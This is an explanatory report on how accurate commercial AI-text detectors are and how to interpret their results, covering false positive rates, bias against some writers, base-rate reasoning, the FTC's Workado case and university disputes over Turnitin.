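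An update needn't make all earlier evidence worthless. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same human texts and count how many verdicts change. On that material,

change in false positive rate ≤ share of human texts whose verdict changed

If an update changes only one verdict in 100,000, the old error rate still holds for practical purposes. Pangram's bug fix in May 2026 changed up to 3% of its results, which is too many to assume that. On those figures alone, a false positive rate of 0.1% could have risen to 3.1%. Pangram promised that the rate would not rise like this, but a customer would need new test results to confirm it.

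If a company updates its detector without notice, users can't make even this comparison, because they don't know when the version changed. Refusing updates isn't a good solution either, because the old version may miss most of the text from a new generator. A university that accepts the update will probably catch more of that text, but no one outside the company will have measured the new version's false positive rate yet.

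## How accurate today's detectors are

Outside researchers have tested particular versions of the main commercial detectors. The best detectors make very few mistakes on ordinary prose, whether written by humans or AI.

### The case for the best detectors

Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. Just over half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and Amazon and restaurant reviews. They had four language models write passages of similar length and content, and tested all the passages with Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and a free RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output.

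At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, OriginalityAI 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. The free classifier flagged 95% of them. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the generator, and GPTZero did about as well. OriginalityAI missed 2.7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's passages but 37% of Claude Opus 4's.

Jabarian and Imas also worked out the best threshold for each detector in each genre. At those thresholds, false flags were more common on short texts:

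| Genre | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Misses followed a similar pattern. Each commercial detector did worst on restaurant reviews, where Pangram missed up to 2% of a model's passages, OriginalityAI up to 4.5% and GPTZero up to 7%. These figures slightly understate every detector's errors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they measured them, and a customer would not know the best thresholds in advance.

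A customer can more realistically decide how many false flags to tolerate, a limit Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap. The customer runs the detector on human text, finds a threshold that keeps the false positive rate under the cap, and sees how much AI text the detector still catches. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of any model's text, while OriginalityAI missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero missed everything, because it had scored about 0.7% of the human passages as high as the AI passages and could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed no more than 2.9%.

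In 2026 Epoch AI ran a test with newer generators and a harder task. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before ChatGPT's release by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. It gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by each author and had each model write a new one in the same style. Each model also wrote passages on the same topics from a plain prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain passages.

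| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 |
| OriginalityAI | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 |

All three detectors missed at most 5% of the imitation fiction. Scientific writing was much harder to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini. Scientific conventions may leave less room for a generator's distinctive patterns.

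A detector's error rate in one test may not hold in another. Of OriginalityAI's 19 false flags in Epoch AI's test, 16 were on fiction, about 10% of the fiction passages. In Jabarian and Imas's earlier test, the company's detector flagged only 0.3% of novel excerpts. Those excerpts came from novels published before 2000, whereas Epoch AI used short fiction, and the company may have changed the detector between tests.

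The choice of product matters even more. In *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier through five tools. Pangram scored every article at 0% AI, and neither OriginalityAI nor Grammarly went above 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, and Sidekicker.ai gave every article at least 71%. The Guild didn't test any AI text, so a tool that labelled everything human would have made no errors.

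### Are detectors still biased against non-native writers?

Much of the distrust of detectors dates from 2023. That January, OpenAI released a classifier that caught only 26% of AI text and falsely flagged 9% of human text, according to *Reimagining pharmacology education*. *AI for scientific integrity* reports that OpenAI withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy.

The same year, Liang and colleagues found that detectors falsely flagged most of the essays they tested from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reprints the study, including a test in which ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays. The detectors then flagged many more of them. This again suggests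 that plain wording was the cause, but those flags were not entirely wrong, because ChatGPT had supplied some of the words.

The best recent evidence comes from Isley, Gaebler and Goel's *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. Applicants in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 cycles had almost no chance to use ChatGPT, which came out the day before the last of those deadlines. Pangram labelled no more than 0.1% of their essays as AI, and GPTZero labelled no more than 0.3% as AI with high confidence. The false positive rate did not appear to be higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

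There were so few false flags that a moderate difference between groups could have gone unnoticed. People who apply to a competitive American programme may also write better English than the average TOEFL candidate. Still, a bias nearly as large as the one in 2023 would have been obvious. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also notes that the 2023 dataset was small and that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers.

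In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free detectors on documents that non-native writers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company. On 104,752 documents from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based on how predictable each word is.

Park and colleagues then tested the versions that Wordvice's human editors had corrected. The share wrongly flagged as AI fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with a classifier called MAGE, but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% with Fast-DetectGPT, a predictability method.

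The study has no comparison group of native writers, so it can't show how much worse non-native writers fare. The 100% figure is also partly due to the researchers converting every detector's scores to a common scale and applying a threshold of 0.5. A different threshold might make some of these detectors more accurate, but someone who downloads one may not know that the threshold needs adjusting.

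The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to how well Pangram or GPTZero works today. It is still a good reason to ask for evidence about any other detector before using it on second-language writing.

### How much can zero errors prove?

Pangram also made no false flags in several tests besides Epoch AI's. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, and neither flagged any. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports no false flags from either detector on 306 unedited research abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

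For a detector that makes no errors on n independent human texts, PCAST's rule gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Test of Pangram | Human texts | False flags | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
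| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |

A small test is much better at showing that a detector is bad than at showing that it is good. Sidekicker.ai rated all ten of the Guild's articles as mostly AI. If its error rate on articles like these were below 74%, that would happen less than 5% of the time.

The limits in the table also assume that the texts are independent. Epoch AI took five passages from each author and acknowledges that these aren't fully independent. If a detector always flagged either all of an author's passages or none, the effective sample size would be 99, the number of authors, and the upper limit would be 3.0% instead of 0.6%.

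Isley and colleagues' data give an idea of which figure is closer. In 2020 Pangram wrongly labelled 1.4% of essays as either AI or mixed, meaning partly AI. If those errors had always struck the same people, about 1.4% of applicants would have had at least one such essay. If they had struck at random, the share among applicants with five essays would have been

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵ = 6.8%

The actual share was 6.3%, so the errors were spread across many applicants almost as if at random. If Pangram behaves similarly on professional writing, its upper limit in Epoch AI's test is closer to 0.6% than to 3%. Another detector might concentrate its errors on fewer people.

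Nakajima and Mizuno's larger test gave a tighter limit, about 0.11%, but it used published abstracts, which a developer could have trained on. The applicants' essays were never public, so they are a fairer test in that respect.

### What to do with a "mixed" verdict

Both Pangram and GPTZero can label a text as mixed. None of Epoch AI's passages were mixed, so it counted that label on an AI passage as a miss. If Epoch AI had counted the label as a detection, Pangram would have missed 6.1% of the imitations instead of 10.1%, and GPTZero 8.8% instead of 10.8%.

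In that test the more generous rule would have cost nothing, because neither detector called any human passage mixed. Among the applicants, it would have cost a great deal:

| Pangram's verdict on essays from 2020 to 2022 | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrongly flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" only | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

An admissions office that investigated everyone whose essay was labeled "mixed" would have wrongly suspected up to one applicant in eight. The error rate depends heavily on how researchers count these intermediate verdicts, as it does with inconclusive answers in firearms studies.

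The two tests also found different rates of mixed verdicts. At the rates found for applicants, Epoch AI's 495 human passages should have produced between 7 and 14 mixed verdicts, but there were none. Isley and colleagues used an older version of the detector, Pangram 3.1, and ordinary applicants write differently from professional authors. Either difference could explain the gap, so a university can't tell from Epoch AI's result alone how often its own students would receive a mixed verdict.

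Formatting can also change a detector's result. Before running the detectors, Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and stray symbols left by file conversion. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, and 865 of those changed from AI to not AI. A teacher who pastes in an essay with the assignment question may get a different result from one who pastes in only the essay.

### Who and what the tests leave out

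Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI included students' coursework. The admissions essays come closest, but applicants write and revise them with unusual care. A detector may score first-year lab reports and timed exam answers quite differently.

Some groups of writers, such as autistic people, hardly appear in the evidence. After autistic writers complained of being falsely accused of using AI, *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general ones. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. With every post cut to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small but unlikely to be chance. The forum someone posts in is only a rough guide to whether they are autistic, and the result may not apply to newer detectors.

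It's hard even to say how accurate that old detector is. Apparently the same free program flagged 95% of Jabarian and Imas's human passages and 93% of Park and colleagues' documents. Differences in the writing can hardly explain such a wide gap. The researchers may have used different settings or read the program's output differently.

A larger gap is that most of these tests compare purely human writing with purely AI writing and leave out edited text. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment on letters to a medical journal. Detectors judged at least 97% of the original letters to be human, but flagged between 75% and 85% of them after ChatGPT polished the prose. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also found high flag rates on polished abstracts, but its prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, which goes well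 beyond correcting grammar.

Recent human writing is also missing, because nobody can be sure that a person wrote it. In the same study, Pangram flagged 14.9% of published abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, or the detector may mistake their prose for AI writing more often. The study couldn't separate these explanations.

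Two good detectors can also disagree about current writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The detectors disagreed on 118. In 108 of those cases, Pangram had labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human, even though the researchers counted GPTZero's mixed verdicts as AI. Pangram's record on older prose suggests that GPTZero missed AI writing in most of those 108 articles, but that record can't establish who wrote a newspaper article in 2025.

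Very short texts give a detector little evidence. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on passages under 50 words and found that, depending on the genre, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human-written passages as AI-generated and GPTZero up to 3.3%. OriginalityAI rejected some of the passages without scoring them. Pangram also missed 22% of the short news passages written by Claude Opus 4, but judging by the percentages, there were probably only nine, so it may have missed just two.

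### Advertised accuracy and the Workado case

Developers have sometimes claimed far better accuracy than outside tests found. When Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism checks, launched its AI detector, it claimed a false positive rate of 1 in 100. *Reimagining pharmacology education* reports that, after real-world use, the company admitted the rate could be up to four times higher in some cases.

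The American company Workado advertised its AI detector as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It said the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged these claims.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built the underlying model or tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. On other kinds of writing, their best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI text.

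In its announcement, the FTC gave the 53% as the accuracy rate and said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is too harsh, because a coin would also get half the human texts wrong, whereas this model, if both figures come from the same test, was right about more than 74.5% of them. The main charge doesn't depend on that comparison, though. The 98.3% may well have been true of research abstracts, but Workado used it to sell a tool for checking marketing copy.

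Workado settled, and the FTC made its order final on 28 August 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025). The company may no longer advertise how well a detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) requires the evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The order binds only Workado, but its timeliness requirement is especially relevant to detectors because their accuracy can drop when a new generator comes out.

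## What a single result proves

Even reliable, current error rates for a detector aren't enough for a university to work out how likely it is that AI wrote a particular flagged essay. The false positive rate is the share of human-written essays that the detector flags, but the university needs the share of flagged essays that humans wrote. Calculating that also requires the base rate, which is the share of all submitted essays that AI wrote.

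### Combining a flag with the base rate

Suppose 10,000 students each hand in an essay and AI wrote 1,000 of them, a base rate of 10%. A detector that catches 99% of AI essays and flags 1% of human ones would flag 990 AI essays and 90 human ones. AI wrote 990 of the 1,080 flagged essays, or about 92%.

The same sum works for any rates. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

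odds that AI wrote a flagged essay = (b × d) / ((1 − b) × f) = b/(1 − b) × d/f

The term b/(1 − b) is the odds that AI wrote the essay before anyone ran the detector, here 1 to 9. The term d/f is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a flag is if AI wrote the essay than if a person did. Here it is 99, so the odds become 99 to 9, or 11 to 1, which is a probability of about 92%. A likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

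A clean result, meaning no flag, has its own likelihood ratio, (1 − d)/(1 − f). For this detector, this ratio is about 0.01, so a clean result lowers the probability that AI wrote the essay from 10% to about 0.1%.

### Why a 1% error rate isn't 99% certainty

The probability that a flagged essay came from AI depends partly on the base rate. Ignoring the base rate leads to the mistaken conclusion that if a detector flags only 1% of human essays, a flagged essay is 99% certain to come from AI. Thompson and Schumann (1987) named this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. An experienced prosecutor had told one of them that if a defendant shares the criminal's blood type, and 10% of people have that type, the defendant is 90% likely to be guilty. The same reasoning would imply that if every lawyer owns a briefcase and only one person in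 ten does, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer.

Thompson and Schumann asked 144 students to judge a man accused of robbing a liquor store in a ski mask. A hair in the mask matched his. Half the students read that there was a 2% chance of such a match if he were innocent, and 16 of those 72 put the probability of his guilt at exactly 98%. The other half read that 2% of people have hair like his, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Only three of them answered 98%, but 12 gave the match no weight, an error Thompson and Schumann call the defense attorney's fallacy. A student's lawyer would make the same error by arguing that a flag is worthless because the detector also flags 90 innocent students, when the flag has raised the probability that the student used AI from 10% to 92%.

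The prosecutor's fallacy reached the US Supreme Court in the case of Troy Brown, whom a Nevada jury convicted of the 1994 rape of a nine-year-old girl. The state's DNA expert put the chance that a random person would share the DNA profile at one in 3 million, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McDaniel v. Brown* (2010). At trial, this became a 99.99967% probability that the DNA was Brown's, as Quimbee's *Brown v. Farwell* recounts. According to a National Academies case study, the Supreme Court found that the expert had confused the chance of a random match with the chance that the DNA came from someone else, and had underestimated the chance that one of Brown's brothers would match. The court still declined to reverse the conviction over these errors because it found the evidence of guilt convincing, as the ABA Journal's *Misstated DNA Probabilities Not Ground for Reversal,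 High Court Says* reports.

The fallacy often does little harm when the likelihood ratio is 3 million. Even if any of 100,000 unrelated men could have left the DNA, a match would put the odds that it was Brown's at about 30 to 1. AI detectors have much lower ratios, so the base rate matters far more.

In *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, Cuellar (2025) restates the fallacy as assuming that both explanations were equally likely before the evidence was considered. If AI wrote half the essays, a flag from the detector above means a 99% chance that AI wrote the flagged essay, but if AI wrote one in a hundred, the chance is only 50%. In Cuellar's example, adapted from a murder case, police find a zipper pull in a suspect's garden that matches the victim's jacket. The match has a likelihood ratio of 101, based on a guess at how many other kinds of pull were in circulation. But the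 state had about 5 million pulls of the matching kind, so the odds that this one came from the jacket are only about one in 5 million.

### When a new model cuts the detection rate

When Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors had trained only on Meta's earlier models, they caught 3.8% of the rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, with the false positive rate still at 1%. Suppose the same happens at the university, and every student who uses AI has switched to the new model. The detector now flags 38 of the 1,000 AI essays, along with the same 90 human ones. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 99 to 3.8, and a flagged essay now has about a 30% chance of being AI-written, so most of the accused students are innocent.

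The university might even take this for good news. Flags have dropped from 1,080 to 128, as if students had given up AI. Administrators who want to estimate the base rate from the flags can use

b = (share of essays flagged − f) / (d − f)

With 1.28% of essays flagged and the old detection rate of 99%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.3%. With the true detection rate of 3.8%, it gives 10%, the same as before.

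On Muse-Glimmer, Pangram caught only about 20% of the rewrites, but it flagged just one of 5,000 human abstracts, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. If the false positive rate is instead 0.11%, the upper confidence limit, the ratio is about 180. The table compares these cases at a base rate of 10%.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability of AI after a flag | Probability of AI after a clean result |
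|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 3.8% | 1% | 3.8 | 30% | 9.7% |
| 20% | 0.02% | 1,000 | 99% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.11% | 180 | 95% | 8.2% |

A flag from Pangram is still strong evidence here, but a clean result is of little use because it lowers the probability that the text is AI-generated only from 10% to about 8%.

A fall in the detection rate therefore always weakens a clean result. It also lowers a flag's likelihood ratio in proportion, but the flag stays convincing if false positives are rare enough. At this base rate, the ratio has to be at least 171 for a flagged essay to have at least a 95% chance of being AI-generated. A detector that catches 99% of AI essays can reach that ratio with a false positive rate of 0.58%. One that catches 20% needs a rate of 0.12% or lower, and one that catches 3.8% needs about 0.02%, or one false flag in 4,500 human essays.

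PCAST distrusts tests that seldom detect anything, because false positives may match or outnumber their rare correct detections. PCAST considers it a fallacy to argue that a test rarely works but worked this time. That objection applies to Pangram unless its false positive rate really is as low as it looks. One more false flag among the 5,000 abstracts would have cut the ratio from 1,000 to 500.

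### What the calculation assumes

The false positive rate has to apply to the person under suspicion. In Brown's case, the figure of one in 3 million applied to strangers, but his brothers, who also lived near the victim, were much more likely to match.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a detector's false-positive rate can shift. The researchers set the threshold of a free, open version of Pangram so that it flagged 1% of the human text in a standard test collection. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages from the same period. In a separate test, the open version caught 72% of AI-generated English text. If it caught the same share on web pages, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of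 72 on the standard collection, 16 on English-only pages and about 2.5 on bilingual pages. At a base rate of 10%, the probability that a flagged text was AI-generated would be 89%, 64% and 22% respectively.

The 95% figure for Pangram is open to the same doubt, because it comes from published abstracts and counts the label "AI-assisted" as a flag. Isley and colleagues found that an older version of Pangram labelled between 1.4% and 2.8% of human admissions essays as AI or mixed. With those false positive rates and a detection rate of 20%, a flagged text would have only a 44% to 61% chance of being AI-generated.

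When a detector is used on a language it was not trained on, a flag can make machine authorship less likely. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free, English-trained detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4% of human passages. The researchers then reset the thresholds so that each detector flagged 1% of one set of human passages. At those thresholds, no detector caught more than 1.3% of the machine text, and four flagged between 1.6% and 2.5% of a new set of human passages. For those four, the likelihood ratio was below 1, so a flag was slight evidence that a person had written the passage.

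The 30% in the university example also assumes that every AI user had switched to the new model. If half of them still used an older one that the detector catches 99% of the time, it would flag 514 AI essays and 90 human ones, so a flagged essay would have an 85% chance of being AI-written. An unflagged essay would have a 5% chance, and nearly all the AI essays the detector missed would come from the new model. But for a student who could only have used the new model, a flag's likelihood ratio is still 3.8, whatever other students used.

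No one knows the true base rate either, and it can vary widely even within one kind of material. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on sites at the centre of the web's network of links and 27.5% on those at its edge.

If a teacher tests only suspicious essays, the share written by AI is probably higher than in the class as a whole. But if the teacher suspected an essay because its prose was smooth and formulaic, and the detector reacts to the same qualities, the teacher is partly counting the same evidence twice.

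### When two detectors agree

A teacher who runs a flagged essay through a second detector also risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose each detector flags 99% of AI essays and 1% of human essays, a likelihood ratio of 99. If their errors are unrelated, the ratios multiply to 9,801. But if each has a 50% chance of repeating the other's false flag, both flag 0.5% of human essays, and the ratio for two flags is at most 0.99/0.005, or 198, twice the ratio for one.

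In 1999, a British jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering two of her babies, after an expert put the chance of two unexplained cot deaths at one in 73 million. Cuellar recounts that the expert got this figure by squaring the chance of one such death, about one in 8,500. Like the researchers who multiplied the tooth measurements, the expert assumed the deaths were independent, but siblings share genes and a home. The figure also isn't the chance that Clark was innocent, since double murders of infants are very rare too. A court overturned the convictions in 2003, after it emerged that the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed test results pointing to a natural death, according to Statistical Consultants Ltd.

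Real detectors can wrongly flag many of the same texts. In the 2023 test of seven detectors on essays by non-native speakers, all seven flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays, as Schnell notes. Their average false positive rate was 61.3%, so if their errors had been unrelated, all seven would be expected to agree in flagging no more than about three essays.

Agreement between two detectors is stronger evidence when they work differently. Visokay and colleagues compared the open Pangram classifier with Binoculars, which measures how predictable text is, on 1.77 million pages from before 2022 that were at least partly in English. The detectors' flags overlapped on 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. In a separate test, 58% of AI texts received both flags. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 190 for two flags, higher than for a flag from either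 detector alone.

Two clean results are less reassuring than they seem, because AI text that one of these detectors missed was also harder for the other to catch. The two versions of Pangram overlapped more in what they missed. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open version had missed, but only 4% of those the open version had caught. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimates because including it would "count the same evidence twice".

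Trying one detector after another until one flags the essay is worse than relying on one good detector. When Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 detectors were run side by side, 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites were flagged by at least one, but so were 11.9% of human abstracts. That is a likelihood ratio of about 8, so if 10% of abstracts were AI rewrites, a flagged abstract would have a 48% chance of being one.

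### How to express the strength of a result

Forensic bodies disagree about what an expert should tell a jury. PCAST wants juries to hear a method's measured error rates. It sees problems with giving them a final probability, because people may start from very different odds and many jurors may not understand how those odds affect the answer.

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends reporting the likelihood ratio and describing its strength in words from a set scale. Cuellar explains that a ratio of 50 counts as "moderate" support, 500 as "moderately strong" and 5,000 as "strong". The ratio of 3.8 is far below the "moderate" example of 50. Cuellar also favours the likelihood ratio, because an expert who gives the probability of guilt has to weigh evidence from outside the laboratory, which is the jury's job.

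But lay people find likelihood ratios hard to understand. The statisticians Lund and Iyer also object that Bayesian reasoning gives a juror no grounds for adopting someone else's ratio. They think experts should give jurors the information they need to work out their own. The same objection applies to detectors, because a company's ratio depends on whose writing the company tested, and a university may have reason to think its students write differently from those people.

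A "percent AI" score usually comes without error rates or a likelihood ratio. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" could be a rescaled model score, a rank within a reference collection or the share of sentences that look machine-made, and in Pangram's case it is a share of the text. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports false positive rates for older detectors, at a threshold of 0.95, ranging from 0% for Binoculars to 75.3% for LLMDet. The same high score can therefore be strong evidence from one detector and nearly worthless from another.

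GPTZero attaches a confidence level of low, medium or high to its labels, but someone still has to measure how often each combination of label and confidence occurs on human writing. Isley and colleagues found that also counting "mixed" labels and lower confidence levels as AI detections raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

Even a score carefully calibrated as a probability depends on the base rate of AI-written texts in the calibration data. If AI wrote half of those texts, a score of 98% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays, an essay with that score has about an 84% chance of being AI-written. Where AI wrote 1% of them, the chance is 33%.

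## How universities, publishers and courts use detector results

A teacher who sees an AI score of 98% seldom has the figures needed to work out the probability that the student used AI, but still has to decide whether to ignore the score, talk to the student or report suspected cheating. Editors, conference organisers and judges face similar choices. Forensic evidence often went wrong at this stage, when people had to interpret a result and act on it. FBI examiners, for example, overstated to juries what hair comparisons could show.

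### The Adelphi case

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in an essay for a world civilisation course. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from a university support programme had helped him with the essay. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, because Turnitin's detector had given it an AI score of 100%. Newby denied the charge. His parents ran the essay through Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT, and by Newby's account both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it.

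The university's academic integrity officer recorded a violation and sent Newby to a plagiarism workshop. The officer wrote in the notice that the professor had found Newby responsible, but the professor told Newby in writing that he had expected the officer's team to review the file and "make their own decision". Each seems to have left the decision to the other. The professor suggested that Newby write back to say that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed, and the same officer denied the appeal two days later.

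Orion Newby's parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. In January 2026, a New York judge annulled the finding against Newby and ordered the university to clear his record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). In such cases, New York courts decide whether a private university acted rationally and followed its own rules, not whether the student cheated. Marber ruled that the professor's email undermined the charge. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the two detector results in his favour, and let one official both issue the finding and hear the appeal.

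The ruling contains no finding that Newby had not used AI, although CBS News reported that it did. It also doesn't address whether Turnitin's detector is reliable. The three detectors can't all have been right about the essay, but the ruling gives no error rate for any of them. Another university could rely on the same detector and win in court if its procedure were fairer.

### Why Vanderbilt and Washington State dropped Turnitin's detector

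Vanderbilt University was an early critic of Turnitin's AI detector, which the company had switched on in April 2023 with less than a day's notice and, at first, no way to switch it off. Turnitin said only that the tool looked for patterns common in AI writing, without saying which. That August, Vanderbilt published *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), which applied Turnitin's claimed 1% false positive rate to the 75,000 papers the university had submitted in 2022. Had the detector existed then, it could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

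Washington State University cancelled its subscription to Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 but kept the company's plagiarism checker. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, the vice provost, Davis (2026), told instructors that the university had run 148,547 pieces of student work through Turnitin in autumn 2024, so a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags.

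The false positive rate applies only to human writing. This hardly affects Vanderbilt's estimate, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so students must have written nearly all of that year's papers themselves. But by autumn 2024, many students were using chatbots. If AI wrote a fifth of the work at Washington State, the expected number of false flags would fall to about 1,190, which is still a large number.

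A bigger weakness is that both universities relied on Turnitin's claimed rate instead of measuring it on their own students' writing. Vanderbilt's 2022 papers would have made a good test set, since almost all were human-written and came from students like those whose work the detector would later check.

Davis also reported that a third of Washington State's hearings on alleged AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had offered only a detector result. The hearing boards refused to convict on a score alone, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the accused were innocent.

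Other universities are leaving Turnitin altogether. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their contracts. These decisions are poor evidence about the detector's accuracy, because the universities are also giving up the plagiarism checker, amid wider questions about how Turnitin is adapting to AI.

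### The case for keeping a detector

Some instructors at Washington State University wanted to keep the detector, and the Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* lists their objections. They argued that the university already banned accusations based on a score alone, so the administration was cancelling the tool over a misuse that its own rules forbade. Some used a high score as a reason to look more closely, for example by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. They also pointed out that teachers of online, writing-heavy courses can't easily switch to classroom exams, and that the university was promoting AI products while taking away a means of catching their misuse.

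The ban protected students once they reached a hearing, but it didn't stop instructors from bringing cases with no evidence besides a detector result. Being cleared only partly makes up for the weeks a student may spend waiting for a hearing. But without a detector, some teachers will rely on their own impression of the prose, and Davis cites research in which even experts wrongly suspected at least 4% of human texts.

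The school district in Broward County, Florida, which has more than 230,000 students, still uses Turnitin's detector. Its director of innovative learning says the tool is for "conversation and feedback, not grading", according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that Turnitin's product chief likewise advised teachers to use a score to start a dialogue with the student. The company warns on its website that a score should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Turnitin also told NPR that it considers avoiding false accusations more important than catching all AI writing.

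Universities that keep Turnitin's detector tend to give staff similar advice about it. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* tells staff that a high score is not proof of misconduct and that formulaic writing may raise the risk of a false positive. The University of Wisconsin-Superior suggests a meeting before any formal process. Its *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection* tells teachers that a student may be able to show tracked changes from a word processor, or may discover that their writing software has AI features they didn't know about.

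Mount Royal University, in Canada, rejects the use of detector scores in misconduct cases. Most Canadian universities decide such cases on the balance of probabilities (whether misconduct is more likely than not), and Mount Royal argues that a detector score can't meet even that standard. It cites Turnitin's own warning as one reason. Since July 2024, Turnitin has also not given a number for results of up to 20%, which it considers less reliable.

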